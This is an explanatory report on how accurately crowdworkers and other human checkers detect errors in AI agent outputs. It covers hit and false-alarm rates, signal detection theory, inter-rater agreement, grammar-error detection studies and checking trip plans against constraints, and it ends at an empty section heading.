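# How reliably crowdworkers detect errors in the output of AI agents

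## What a crowdworker check is and how its accuracy is measured

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. A user might ask one to book a table, compare bus fares or change a setting in a phone app. Its developer needs to know how often it succeeds. For computer code, a program can often check the result by running tests. No such program exists for many tasks on the open web, so developers ask people to check the results. Some of these people are crowdworkers, who sign up with an online platform, such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and earn money for short tasks. Each worker looks at what the agent did and passes or fails it, and the developer reports the share of passes as the agent's success rate.

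A checker is anyone whom researchers ask to find errors in an output. Some studies use crowdworkers, while others use contractors, students, employees or experts, and the type of checker a study used matters a good deal.

### From the agent's output to a success rate

An agent can leave several things to check: the text it wrote, such as an email or report; the plan it made before acting; its final answer; and the trace, a record of its steps that includes actions, explanations and screenshots. The outcome is separate from all of these. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight booking. The agent's last message may read "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

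The errors a worker can catch therefore depend on what the developer shows. A worker can spot a grammatical slip from the text alone, but must compare the answer with the request to notice a violated constraint (a stated requirement, such as a budget, a word limit or a date). Detecting an unsupported claim requires the source, and detecting a faulty action requires the trace or the state of the website afterwards. For example, a worker who sees only the agent's final message cannot discover that the reservation it reports does not exist.

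*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a crowd evaluation of web agents. The researchers recruited Prolific workers in five English-speaking countries, all with past approval rates of at least 90%. They told each worker to write a task that required clicking through websites and that a search page or a chatbot could not answer. Two agents, built on randomly chosen language models, then attempted it. The worker saw both outputs, both traces and an animation of each browser session, marked every step as correct or incorrect relative to the agent's own goal for that step, and voted for one agent or declared a tie. A session took about 35 minutes and paid about $8 an hour. The researchers approved 213 responses but kept only 109, from 98 workers, excluding the rest because of outages, logging faults and invalid entries. They used a statistical model to turn the votes into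 a ranking. In a follow-up, new Prolific workers compared the same pairs of agents on 25 of the tasks and took 57 seconds on average to reach a verdict, which is a short time to review two traces.

Votes of this kind rank agents against each other, but measuring a success rate requires a pass or fail judgment on each output. In *VeriLA* (2025), Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test judged whether an agent's answer to one part of a school mathematics problem succeeded. They saw the agent's role, its input and the evaluation criteria. Three workers labelled each item, for about $14 an hour. *DigiData* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark from Meta with 309 goals in 37 phone apps. Human operators prepare the phone, watch the agent work, stop it if it does something unsafe, and then decide whether it reached the goal. The agent's success rate is the average of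 those decisions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the decision can be hard even for careful workers, and they supply written instructions for recognising success in each task.

### Seeded errors and reference labels

To measure how often checkers are right, researchers need an independent way to know the correct verdict. They can deliberately add errors to the outputs (seeded errors), or they can ask better-qualified people to judge the same outputs and treat those verdicts as correct (reference labels).

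Seeding errors gives an exact count of misses, but the result depends on who wrote the errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers with 100 errors spread over scientific papers, ten in each. The first set was so basic that the models found it easy, and a hit rate from it would have overstated any checker's ability. Making a harder set required deleting information from the papers as well as inserting mistakes. Wording can also make inserted errors easier to spot. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), where a language model wrote contradictions into papers, every AI reviewer did worse on real mistakes than on the planted ones. These results don't show whether human checkers have the same gap, but it would be rash to assume they don't.

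Testing only with planted errors also fails to measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which again tests AI systems, addresses this by giving the reviewer one clean copy of each paper and three copies with four errors each, graded from subtle to blatant. The paper acknowledges that its mix of errors may still differ from what occurs naturally. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design tests of how well people work with an AI assistant. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, they try to narrow the difference between planted and natural errors by planting types that earlier studies found common in machine-written summaries, such as content that is not in the source. They insert the errors with code because the model refused when they instructed it to state a falsehood.

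Reference labels avoid the artificiality of seeded errors, since the errors are the agent's own. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 traces of phone agents as success or failure, with two to four students on each trace. Any two of them agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion. But the students may also have made mistakes, and there were no seeded errors to measure how often.

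For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), Rosset, Sharma and colleagues had contracted annotators, not crowdworkers, judge 106 traces of a web agent after ten practice traces with known answers. The annotators then saw the verdict and reasoning of an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. They reversed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure. Some may have deferred to the judge, but one annotator described specific oversights and became "more cautious about rewarding plausibility over verified completion". Rosset and colleagues also had an expert re-examine 30 traces that the human annotators of an existing benchmark, AgentRewardBench, had labelled successful. The expert rejected 8 of them but used Rosset and colleagues' own guidelines, so part of the difference may come from the change in standard rather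 than from missed errors.

*STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) reports one similar case. The task was to recommend three wireless printers under $150 with two particular printing features. A human annotator passed one agent's list even though it did not meet all the requirements. Another agent given the same task had stated that none of its printers fully met them.

These mistakes distort the scores when researchers use the labels to score crowdworkers. If a label wrongly reads "success", researchers count a false alarm against a worker who spots the fault and mark a worker who misses it as correct.

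### Hit rate, false-alarm rate, precision and accuracy

Suppose the right verdicts are known. Four measures then describe a checker:

- The hit rate H is the share of faulty outputs that the checker flags.
- The false-alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs that the checker wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are faulty.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts, flags and passes together, that are correct.

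Precision and accuracy also depend on error prevalence, the share of faulty outputs in the batch, whereas H and F do not if the checker behaves the same way at any prevalence.

Suppose a worker checks 40 outputs, 10 of them faulty, and flags 6 of the faulty ones and 3 of the 30 sound ones. Then H = 6/10 = 0.6 and F = 3/30 = 0.1. Six of the 9 flags are correct, so precision is 67%. The worker judges 6 faulty and 27 sound outputs correctly, 33 of 40 in total, so accuracy is 82.5%.

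That score is less impressive than it sounds. A worker who flags nothing, perhaps because he never reads the outputs, is right about all 30 sound ones and scores 75%. Most of the first worker's accuracy comes from the high share of sound outputs in the batch, and the idle worker would score even higher if the agent made fewer errors. His hit rate is zero, which shows that he caught no errors. But a worker who flags everything has a perfect hit rate, so a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion", as Peh and colleagues put it.

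The definitions above treat an error as the positive case, but papers on agent evaluation often treat a success as the positive case. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, precision is the share of *passed* traces that truly succeeded. When Rosset and colleagues report a "false positive", they mean a failure that somebody credited as a success, which is a missed error under the definitions above, not a false alarm.

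If workers only pass or fail an output, a worker who fails a faulty output because of an error it doesn't contain still scores a hit. Asking workers to point to the error prevents this.

### Sensitivity and criterion

H and F both depend on how well the worker can tell faulty outputs from sound ones and on how readily the worker flags outputs. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology and engineering, measures these two factors separately.

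The theory supposes that every output gives the checker an impression of wrongness, stronger or weaker. For sound outputs these impressions follow a bell curve with mean 0; for faulty outputs, a bell curve with mean d′. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The checker flags an output whenever the impression exceeds some threshold t. Let z be the inverse normal function, so that z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Then z(F) = −t and z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting the first from the second removes the threshold:

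d′ = z(H) − z(F)

This is sensitivity, the distance between the two curves. A checker who cannot tell faulty from sound has d′ = 0, however many outputs he flags. Averaging the two values and changing the sign gives the criterion:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The criterion c equals t − d′/2, the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive when a worker is reluctant to flag items and negative when the worker flags them readily. Both d′ and c suit any task that involves finding faults among sound items. *A dynamic backrest may help accommodate trunk movement* (2026), an experiment on office chairs, used them to score how well its participants proofread.

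For the worker in the example, z(0.6) ≈ 0.25 and z(0.1) ≈ −1.28, so d′ ≈ 1.53 and c ≈ 0.51. A more suspicious colleague flags 8 of the faulty outputs and 7 of the sound ones.

| Worker | Faulty flagged (of 10) | Sound flagged (of 30) | Precision | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in the example | 6 | 3 | 67% | 82.5% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| More suspicious worker | 8 | 7 | 53% | 77.5% | 1.57 | −0.06 |
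| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 75% | undefined | undefined |
| Flags everything | 10 | 30 | 25% | 25% | undefined | undefined |

The two workers who read the outputs are about equally good at telling faulty outputs from correct ones, but the suspicious worker needs less evidence to call an output faulty. Her accuracy is lower, although she lets through half as many faulty outputs as the other worker.

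The best threshold for flagging an output depends on the prevalence of errors and on the stakes. Peh and colleagues give the standard result that a checker should flag an output when their impression of it is at least β times more likely to come from a faulty output than from a sound one. Here β is the ratio of sound to faulty outputs, multiplied by how much the verdict on a sound output matters relative to the verdict on a faulty one. With 30 sound outputs, 10 faulty ones and equal stakes, β = 3. At d′ = 1.53 that corresponds to c ≈ 0.72, which is even higher than the first worker's threshold, so a checker who wants only to maximise accuracy should let many errors through. If the verdict on a faulty output matters three times as much as the verdict on a sound one, β falls to 1 and c to 0, close to the suspicious worker's threshold.

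The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This happens often when a batch contains few errors. The usual remedy is to add one half to each count of flags and one to each total, but it is imperfect. For the worker who flags nothing, it gives H = 0.5/11 and F = 0.5/31, so d′ ≈ 0.45. This slight apparent skill comes purely from the unequal numbers of faulty and sound outputs. Peh and colleagues advise estimating sensitivity across several tasks, and this example supports their advice.

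### Agreement between workers

Many crowd evaluations have neither seeded errors nor reference labels, and instead report how much the workers agree with each other. Two workers who pass nearly everything can agree on most items by chance, so researchers correct for this. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) surveys the measures. Cohen's kappa, for two workers, is κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and P_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each worker flags. Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − D_o/D_e, compares observed disagreement (D_o) with expected disagreement (D_e), and works with any number of workers and with missing verdicts. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, but neither compares the verdicts with the correct answers.

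Workers who agree more can be less accurate. If two workers check the 40 outputs described earlier and each flags the same 6 of the 10 faulty ones and nothing else, they agree completely, so kappa and alpha are both 1. But both miss the same 4 errors, so each is right 90% of the time. If two other workers each flag 8 faulty outputs and no sound ones, but miss different pairs, each is right 95% of the time. They disagree on 4 outputs, so P_o = 0.9. Each flags a fifth of the batch, so P_e = 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and kappa and alpha are both about 0.69.

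*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) explains the distinction using measurement theory. Random errors make a measurement unreliable, so its result changes when it is repeated. Systematic errors make it invalid, and repetition does not reveal them. If workers tend to believe a confident final message, they will believe the same false ones and agree on the wrong judgment. James adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement.

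Kappa can move in the opposite direction from raw agreement, and neither measures how many errors annotators catch. For example, the contracted annotators in Rosset and colleagues' study disagreed on the outcome of 22 of the 106 traces before they saw the LLM judge's reasoning, for a kappa of 0.57. After seeing it, they reversed a sixth of their verdicts, so they had evidently shared a number of oversights, or at least came to think so. They then disagreed on only 18 traces, but kappa fell to 0.53, probably because "failure" had become the common verdict, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

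Disagreement is more informative because it sets an upper limit on average accuracy, though not a minimum. When two workers give opposite verdicts on an output that is either faulty or sound, one of them must be wrong. Disagreement on 22 of 106 traces therefore means that the average annotator erred on at least 11, so average accuracy was at most about 90%.

Crowdworkers often disagree far more than that. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers rated 900 single responses from AI assistants, not agent traces. The study included attention checks (items with an obvious right answer, which expose workers who are not reading), but the alpha between each worker and the average of the others was only 0.32. In the follow-up by Anupam and colleagues, the majority of the new workers matched the original vote on 63.2% of the questions, and on 100% when ties were removed. The workers could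 evidently agree on which agent had done better, but the study had no reference labels, so the match rate does not show whether the preferred agent had completed the task.

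## Detecting grammatical mistakes

People overlook many grammatical mistakes that they would recognise at once if somebody pointed to them, because they read for meaning and often correct small faults in their heads without noticing. Grammar still looks like the easiest thing for a crowdworker to check, since the mistake usually lies within a single sentence and a fluent speaker can recognise it without consulting a source or a trace.

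### Reading for meaning

*Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading* (Staub, Dodge and Cohen, 2018) measured how often readers overlook repeated and omitted words. The participants were 51 students, all native English speakers, who read for comprehension while a device tracked their eyes. The researchers wrote 36 sentences, each in one correct version and three faulty ones. For example, "Amanda jumped off the swing" became "off the the swing", "off the swing swing" or "off swing". Each student saw one version of every sentence, mixed in with 72 correct sentences that came with questions about their content. After reading each of the 36, the student removed it from the screen and said whether anything had been wrong with it.

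| Version of the sentence | Share flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.1% | – |
| Noun repeated | 90.2% | 3.16 |
| "The" omitted | 67.5% | 2.32 |
| "The" repeated | 45.8% | 1.76 |

The last column shows sensitivity, calculated from the rates for all students together. The students almost never flagged a correct sentence and noticed nearly every doubled noun, but they missed more than half of the doubled "the"s.

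Skipping explained only a small part of the misses, although Staub and colleagues had expected it to be the cause, since readers often skip short words. Students reported an error only 66% of the time even when their eyes landed on both copies of "the". The researchers propose that readers unconsciously treat a doubled or missing "the" as a slip of the eyes rather than a fault in the text, because the eyes often land on "the" after the reader has already recognised it, or jump over it by accident. It is harder to blame the eyes for a doubled noun. *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021) reviews several experiments of this kind and finds that when readers miss an error, their eye movements generally show no sign that they registered it. *Limits on failure to notice word transpositions during sentence reading* (Huang and Staub,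 2021) cites earlier work in which people sometimes judged the scrambled sentence "The white was cat big" to be grammatical.

The students answered 93% of the content questions correctly, and those who scored higher were not significantly better at spotting a doubled or missing "the". A comprehension question can therefore show that a worker has read a text, but it is a poor way to predict whether the worker will catch small mistakes in it.

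These rates may not apply to crowdworkers. Staub and colleagues think the rates may overstate how often people detect errors in ordinary reading, because the students knew they would be asked about errors. But a crowdworker told to look for mistakes can reread the sentence, which the students could not do once they had removed it.

### Crowd proofreading and annotation

Crowdworkers were proofreading well before language models wrote fluent text. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes a Microsoft Word add-in that sent people's writing to Mechanical Turk workers, who shortened or proofread it. Workers who received a whole paragraph often did the minimum. One, given a school essay full of errors, only inserted a single character to correct one spelling mistake. Others introduced new mistakes.

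Bernstein and colleagues split editing into three stages. In the find stage, each worker marks at least one phrase or sentence that needs editing. Passages that at least 20% of the workers marked go on to the fix stage, where three to five workers rewrite each one. In the verify stage, three to five people who did none of the rewriting vote on the results.

The researchers tested this on five short texts in which they had labelled 49 errors of spelling, grammar and style. The workers caught 33 of them (67%), while Word's checker caught 15, and the winning rewrites repaired 29 of the 33. The rate varied a lot from text to text. Workers caught all 9 errors in a paragraph where Word had found none, but only 5 of 12 in a paragraph of learner's English, partly because they did not know the term "GUI" and so could not tell that the writer needed the plural. Proofreading this way was also expensive.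 The 49-word paragraph in which Word had found no errors took 77 workers and cost $4.76.

The 67% figure probably overstates the share of errors that workers noticed. Bernstein and colleagues counted an error as caught if it lay anywhere inside a marked passage, so a minor error in the same passage as an obvious one counted even if no worker had seen it. All four errors that workers caught but failed to fix shared a passage with at least one other error.

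A second result from the same paper is closer to checking an agent's output, because workers judged finished text. When the add-in shortened people's writing, workers suggested 126 rewrites, of which the researchers judged 37 ungrammatical. The vote in the verify stage removed 19 of those 37 (a hit rate of 51%) and 15 of the 89 grammatical rewrites (a false-alarm rate of 17%), which gives a d′ of about 1. The false-alarm rate may be too high, since voters were also supposed to reject rewrites that changed the meaning, and some of the 15 may have done so. That instruction does not explain the missed errors, which got past a majority vote rather than one careless person.

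*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes et al., 2021) presents SCARECROW, a method in which Mechanical Turk workers mark the faulty words in a paragraph and assign each fault to one of ten types. The paragraphs were continuations of news stories, written by journalists or by models up to GPT-3, so the study covers single responses rather than the work of agents. Workers received $40 to take a training course with a test, and those who scored at least 90 out of 100 could then annotate paragraphs for $3.50 each. Ten workers read each of 1,308 paragraphs, because pilot studies had shown that a single worker had only a low to moderate chance of finding a given error.

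To see how much one worker finds, Dou and colleagues compared each worker's marks with those of the other nine. For grammar and usage, the single worker marked only 4% of the words that the others had marked, and the others had marked 30% of the words that the single worker marked. For needless repetition, these figures were 35% and 88%. Only two of the ten error types, common sense and encyclopedic fact, had a lower first figure than grammar, although one would expect grammatical errors to be the easiest to detect.

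That 4% shows that ten trained people, reading the same paragraph for bad grammar, mark largely different words. It does not measure the share of real errors that a worker catches, because the marks of nine other people include everything that any one of them disliked and are a poor substitute for a list of real errors. A worker who marked the right words but called them "incoherent" was also counted as having missed a grammatical error.

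### Grammar, travel plans and images in a 2026 experiment

In a more recent experiment, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had crowdworkers judge grammar to study how people form beliefs about an AI's accuracy and when they delegate tasks to it. They recruited American adults on Prolific with at least 100 previous submissions and a 90% approval rating, and paid them £2.25 plus a bonus of up to £3. Of 293 submissions, they discarded 18 for failed comprehension checks and 35 for breaking the rules, such as by trying to access the solutions behind the web page, which left 240 participants.

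Each participant did ten items of each of three tasks, in random order:

- In the grammar task, they judged whether a sentence was correct. The sentences came from CoNLL-2014, a public test set for software that corrects grammar.
- In the travel task, they planned a one-day trip that had to meet several constraints. The researchers had built each item so that only one itinerary was right.
- In the image task, they answered questions about pictures that called for everyday knowledge.

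For each item, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let an AI answer, and then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one. The AI was a script that answered 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel items and 90% of the image items correctly, so on grammar, guessing at random would have been more accurate than relying on the AI.

People delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. With these beliefs held equal, the odds of delegating were more than twice as high for travel as for grammar, and about three times as high for images as for grammar. After each answer from the AI, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under probability theory.

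Biswas and colleagues also report that beliefs carry over between tasks. Participants who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, began the next with a belief 3 points higher. Much of this may be because some people rate AI highly throughout. When the researchers looked only at changes within each participant, the 3 points shrank to 0.4 and were no longer statistically significant, although this is a weak test with only two observations per person. The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task had a small effect, with an increase from 30% to 90% raising the next starting belief by about 5 points.

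The study measured beliefs, confidence, trust and delegation. Its hypotheses and main outcomes do not include the accuracy of participants' own answers, so it does not report unaided accuracy for grammar, travel planning or images. Scores on the items that participants answered themselves would not provide it either, because participants chose those items, tended to choose them when they felt confident, and had seen the correct answers to earlier ones. The study also did not have anybody check an agent's output. In the travel task, for example, participants who didn't delegate had to make a plan, which is a different skill from finding errors in someone else's.

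### Disputed errors

Biswas and colleagues took their correct answers for the grammar task from the test set, so they counted any participant who disagreed with a label as wrong. But experts can differ over a comma, an unusual preposition or a clumsy phrase, even if they all agree that "the the" is a mistake. They can also agree that a sentence is faulty but differ over what the fault is. Staub and colleagues used some sentences that were missing "the", and point out that a reader could often repair these by adding "a" or making the noun plural instead.

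In both crowd studies, it was sometimes unclear what counted as a grammatical error. One author whose draft went through Soylent preferred to write a dash as three hyphens, and the workers corrected it. Whether that counts as catching an error depends on who lists the errors, and Bernstein and colleagues made the list themselves. In SCARECROW, the workers' marks for minor grammatical errors varied so much that Dou and colleagues left them out of the analysis. Including them would have lowered Krippendorff's alpha for grammar to 0.56.

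Neither study had independent experts label the same text, so neither measures how much experts disagree. Such disagreement can lower a worker's measured hit rate. Suppose one expert marks 50 errors in a set of emails, and a second, equally good expert accepts only 40 of them. A worker catches 36 of those 40 and leaves the 10 disputed passages alone. The worker's hit rate is 72% (36/50) against the first expert's list, but 90% (36/40) against the errors both experts accept. The second expert would score at most 80% on the first expert's list, so a score of 72% on that list does not show that the worker is far from perfect.

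Scoring only the undisputed errors avoids this but makes the test easier, because the errors everyone accepts are probably the most conspicuous. Experts also overlook errors. The Soylent paper contains a sentence with "introduce" where it needs "introducing". Eight authors, six reviewers and Word's grammar checker all missed it, and crowdworkers later found it, so a reference label based on the authors' reading would have been wrong.

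Disagreement cannot explain all the misses, though. Nobody defends a doubled "the", and the students still missed it more often than not.

### What is left to notice

Language models now seldom make grammatical mistakes, a change already visible in 2021. In the SCARECROW study, the paragraphs GPT-3 wrote with the best settings drew no more error marks than the journalists' paragraphs did. A worker who checks an agent's email for bad grammar will therefore usually find none, and many of the worker's flags will be wrong. Suppose 10 sentences in 1,000 lack a "the", and a checker performs like the students. The checker would flag about 7 of the 10, along with about 31 error-free sentences, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. This assumes the checker stays as alert when errors are rare, which is doubtful.

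Readers nevertheless often judge a text by its form. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 untrained Mechanical Turk workers whether a person or a model had written each of five stories, news articles or recipes. Workers were right 58% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 50% of the time, no better than chance, when it was GPT-3. The researchers classified the reasons given in 150 of the responses about GPT-3 and found that 47% concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, while only 25% concerned what the text said. Some workers took grammatical errors as a sign of a machine ("Usually AI has terrible grammer [sic] and messes up"), and others took them as a sign of a human.

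The study shows where untrained readers look but not how many errors they catch, because guessing who wrote a text is a different task from finding its errors. But it suggests a risk for agent evaluation. If workers expect faulty output to read badly, good writing will reassure them, even when an agent has written a clear, grammatical email that confirms the wrong date. The flaws that remain in agents' writing are mostly problems of tone, repetition and awkward phrasing. Agents also occasionally leave out a small word, which readers tend to fill in without noticing.

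Clark and colleagues also tried to redirect workers' attention. They told a new group that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them, but accuracy was still only 52%. Another group practised on three examples and saw the right answer and an explanation after each. Half of the reasons this group gave concerned content, twice the earlier share, but their accuracy rose only to 55%, so looking at the content was not enough to make them good judges of it.

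## Detecting violated constraints

A trip plan can be well written and accurate in every detail and still exceed the user's budget. To notice this, a checker has to compare the plan with each constraint in the request. Each comparison takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can cause the checker to miss a violation. This can happen even though checking looks easier than making a plan, which is what participants did in Biswas and colleagues' travel task.

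### A trip plan with eight constraints

Suppose a user asks an agent to plan a trip to Lisbon for two people and sets eight constraints. The agent returns a two-page plan, and a crowdworker has to decide whether it meets all eight.

| Constraint | What the worker has to do | How a violation can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of at most €1,200 | Find every price, multiply by people or nights, add up | The worker trusts the total that the agent states |
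| Arrive on Friday 11 June, leave on Monday 14 June | Compare the flight and hotel dates with the request | The flights are right, but the hotel booking ends on Sunday |
| Every sight open at the time of the visit | Look up the opening hours of each sight | The worker checks the hours but not the weekly closing day |
| A vegan main course at every restaurant | Read each menu | The plan calls a restaurant "vegetarian-friendly" |
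| No walk longer than 20 minutes | Look up the walk between each stop and the next | The worker looks up two walks and assumes the rest are fine |
| At most three sights a day | Count the sights for each day | A fourth sight appears in a sentence about lunch |
| Two free hours every afternoon | Subtract the end of one activity from the start of the next | The journey between them uses up part of the gap |
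| An indoor alternative for each day, in case of rain | Look for one on each of the four days | Three days have one and the fourth has none |

For every row, the worker must remember the constraint, find the relevant parts of the plan, calculate or compare, and decide. Workers easily forget a constraint if they read the request once and then read the plan from start to finish. By the time they reach Sunday in the plan, they may be thinking about prices and opening hours and have forgotten about the free afternoons. Forgetting a constraint doesn't make them feel doubt, so they may pass the plan with confidence.

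Workers checking the budget can go wrong in finding the costs or in adding them up. Suppose the plan opens with "Here is your Lisbon trip for under €1,200". It then lists flights at €180 per person, a hotel at €140 a night for three nights, meals at €75 a day for four days, and €135 for tickets and transport. With two travellers, the total is €360 + €420 + €300 + €135 = €1,215, which is over the limit. A worker who overlooks "per person" counts one flight, gets €1,035 and passes the plan. Workers can also pass it without adding anything up, because they believe the opening sentence.

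*The Ability of Large Language Models to Evaluate Constraint-Satisfaction in Agent Responses* (Madmoni, Zait and colleagues, 2024) calls such a reassuring statement a "positive distractor". Its dataset has 405 items, each with a request, one numerical constraint and a response, which is a meal plan, daily schedule or workout. A single model wrote the responses, and people edited and labelled them. The arithmetic is elementary-school level, but the numbers are scattered through the text, and the checker often has to repeat the calculation for each day. Madmoni and colleagues tested eight language models on the dataset, but no people. Most of the models were more accurate when the response satisfied the constraint than when it violated it, and their errors came mainly from faulty reasoning rather than arithmetic mistakes. It is unclear whether human checkers share this pattern, but they face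 the same misleading statements.

Two workers who both calculate the total correctly can still give opposite verdicts, because some workers will think that €15 is too little to matter.

### Why omissions are hard to see

The missing indoor alternative is probably harder to notice than a wrong price. The worker reads the price even if they aren't thinking about the budget, but they can notice the missing alternative only by checking each of the four days against the constraint. The students in Staub and colleagues' experiment noticed most missing "the"s, but a sentence without its "the" sounds wrong, while a plan with no rainy-day option for Monday reads normally.

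Missing information can also be harder to notice when the response contains related information. *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song et al., 2024) gives an example in which a user asked for five first-date ideas for different budgets, with an estimated cost for each. The response described a picnic as very affordable and a cooking class as more expensive, but gave no amounts. GPT-4, acting as an LLM judge, accepted that the ideas suited different budgets. The correct answer was "no", because the response could not show this without the costs.

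### One verdict or eight questions

If a developer asks only for an overall verdict, careful and careless work can look the same. One violation is enough to fail the plan, but a worker has to make all eight checks to justify passing it, and the developer can't tell from a "pass" how many the worker made.

The alternative is to ask a separate yes-or-no question for each constraint, such as "Does the plan include an indoor alternative for each of the four days?" The worker no longer has to remember the constraints and knows to look for the item that might be missing, but finding the prices and adding them up is as hard as before.

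Qin and colleagues tested whether asking a separate question about each requirement makes checkers more consistent. Three experts in language processing judged individual responses from five models to 50 instructions. They first gave each response an overall mark from 1 to 5, and later answered a yes-or-no question for each requirement. From each set of judgments, the researchers determined which model in every pair had done better on an instruction, or whether the two had tied. Agreement among the experts, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.284 with overall marks and 0.532 with separate questions. Some of the gain may come from familiarity, since the experts had already read every response before they answered the questions. Higher agreement also doesn't prove that the judgments were more accurate.

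Separate questions didn't remove disagreement either. On 30% to 40% of the questions, one of the three experts dissented for at least two of the five responses. Some questions, such as whether a title was "appealing" or a letter was "around 250 words", had no exact answer.

Somebody also has to write the questions, and a worker who follows a list may check nothing else. In *TRUEBench*, Park, Song and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier benchmark's request to translate a text into Chinese. The checklist questions were whether the response contained only the translation and whether it had translated the numbers, so a translation that changed the meaning could pass. Park and colleagues had in-house annotators write down such unstated constraints too. They warn that lists written by people can contain mistakes, gaps and unnecessary conditions, so they used a language model to look for these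 and had the annotators correct them. For *XIFBench* (2025), a model wrote the questions, and two annotators reviewed those for a 10% sample of the instructions. They checked, among other things, that the instruction explicitly stated the requirement. Such a list for the Lisbon trip would omit the obvious requirement that the flight lands before the first museum visit.

### Crowdworkers, experts and GPT-4 in 2024

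Qin and colleagues then gave the same 50 instructions and responses to Mechanical Turk workers who had at least 500 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%. The workers could answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" and could search the internet. The guidelines ruled out a "yes" for even a tiny mistake. Three workers did each task, and the researchers used the majority answer. They also asked an early version of GPT-4 the questions, one after another.

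| Checker | Accuracy, easy instructions | Accuracy, hard instructions | Accuracy, all | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (majority of three) | Reference | Reference | Reference | 24 hours | $1,416 |
| Mechanical Turk workers (majority of three) | 90% | 81% | 84% | 36 hours | $187.50 |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 87% | 89% | 1 hour | $19.40 |

The paper lists the experts' accuracy as 100%, but only because their majority vote determined the reference labels. The workers cost about an eighth as much as the experts, and GPT-4 cost about a tenth as much as the workers.

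The workers' 84% may also overstate how well they detect errors. Qin and colleagues don't report a hit rate. Later in the paper, GPT-4 judged that six models, some of them newer, met between 78% and 89% of the requirements. If the five models that the workers checked did about as well, somebody who answered "yes" every time would have been right about as often as the workers. One of the five was a small, weak model, so the five may have met a smaller share of the requirements.

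The task also gave workers little reason to be thorough. It paid $1 for checking five responses to one instruction, which required about 22 answers on average. If the 36 hours are total working time, workers spent about 14 minutes on each task and earned roughly $4 an hour.

Small error rates on individual questions added up to large error rates in comparisons between models. When Qin and colleagues used the workers' answers to decide which of two models had done better on an instruction, the result matched the experts' only 51.6% of the time and ranked the models in the opposite order 13.7% of the time. With GPT-4's answers, the result matched the experts' 59% of the time and ranked the models in the opposite order 3% of the time.

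### The price of splitting

Splitting a verdict into many questions creates many opportunities for a false alarm. Let f be the false-alarm rate for one constraint and n the number of constraints. If the worker's judgments are independent and one "no" is enough to fail the plan, the probability of failing a fully compliant plan is

F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A worker who wrongly rejects 5% of satisfied constraints (f = 5%) would fail F = 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34% of perfect plans with eight constraints each (n = 8). To keep F at 5%, the worker could wrongly reject only about 0.6% of satisfied constraints. F rises with the number of constraints. In TravelPlanner, a benchmark for travel agents, a plan must satisfy 13 constraints at once, eight of common sense and five from the user's request (*HiMAP-Travel*, 2026). TravelPlanner checks these with software, but a worker with the same 5% false-alarm rate would fail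 49% of compliant plans.

False alarms also make it harder to tell good plans from bad ones. Suppose a plan violates exactly one constraint and the worker catches a violation 70% of the time. The worker passes the plan only if they miss the violation and raise no false alarm on the other seven constraints, so the hit rate for the whole plan is 1 − 0.3 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 79%. This exceeds 70% only because workers fail some plans for the wrong reason. Sensitivity falls from d′ ≈ 2.2 for a single question to about 1.2 for the plan.

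The judgments are unlikely to be fully independent. A worker who dislikes a plan may reject several of its constraints together, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer plans. F could range from 5%, if the false alarms all fell on the same plans, to 40%, if no two fell on the same plan, so 34% is near the pessimistic end.

A developer can avoid most of the effect of false alarms by reporting the share of constraints met, as Qin and colleagues do, instead of the share of plans that meet all of them. With eight constraints per plan and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, perfect plans would then score 95% rather than 66%. But a plan for the wrong weekend would score seven out of eight, even though the user could not use it. For this reason, Park and colleagues fail a response if it breaks any constraint.

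### Trained and expert checkers

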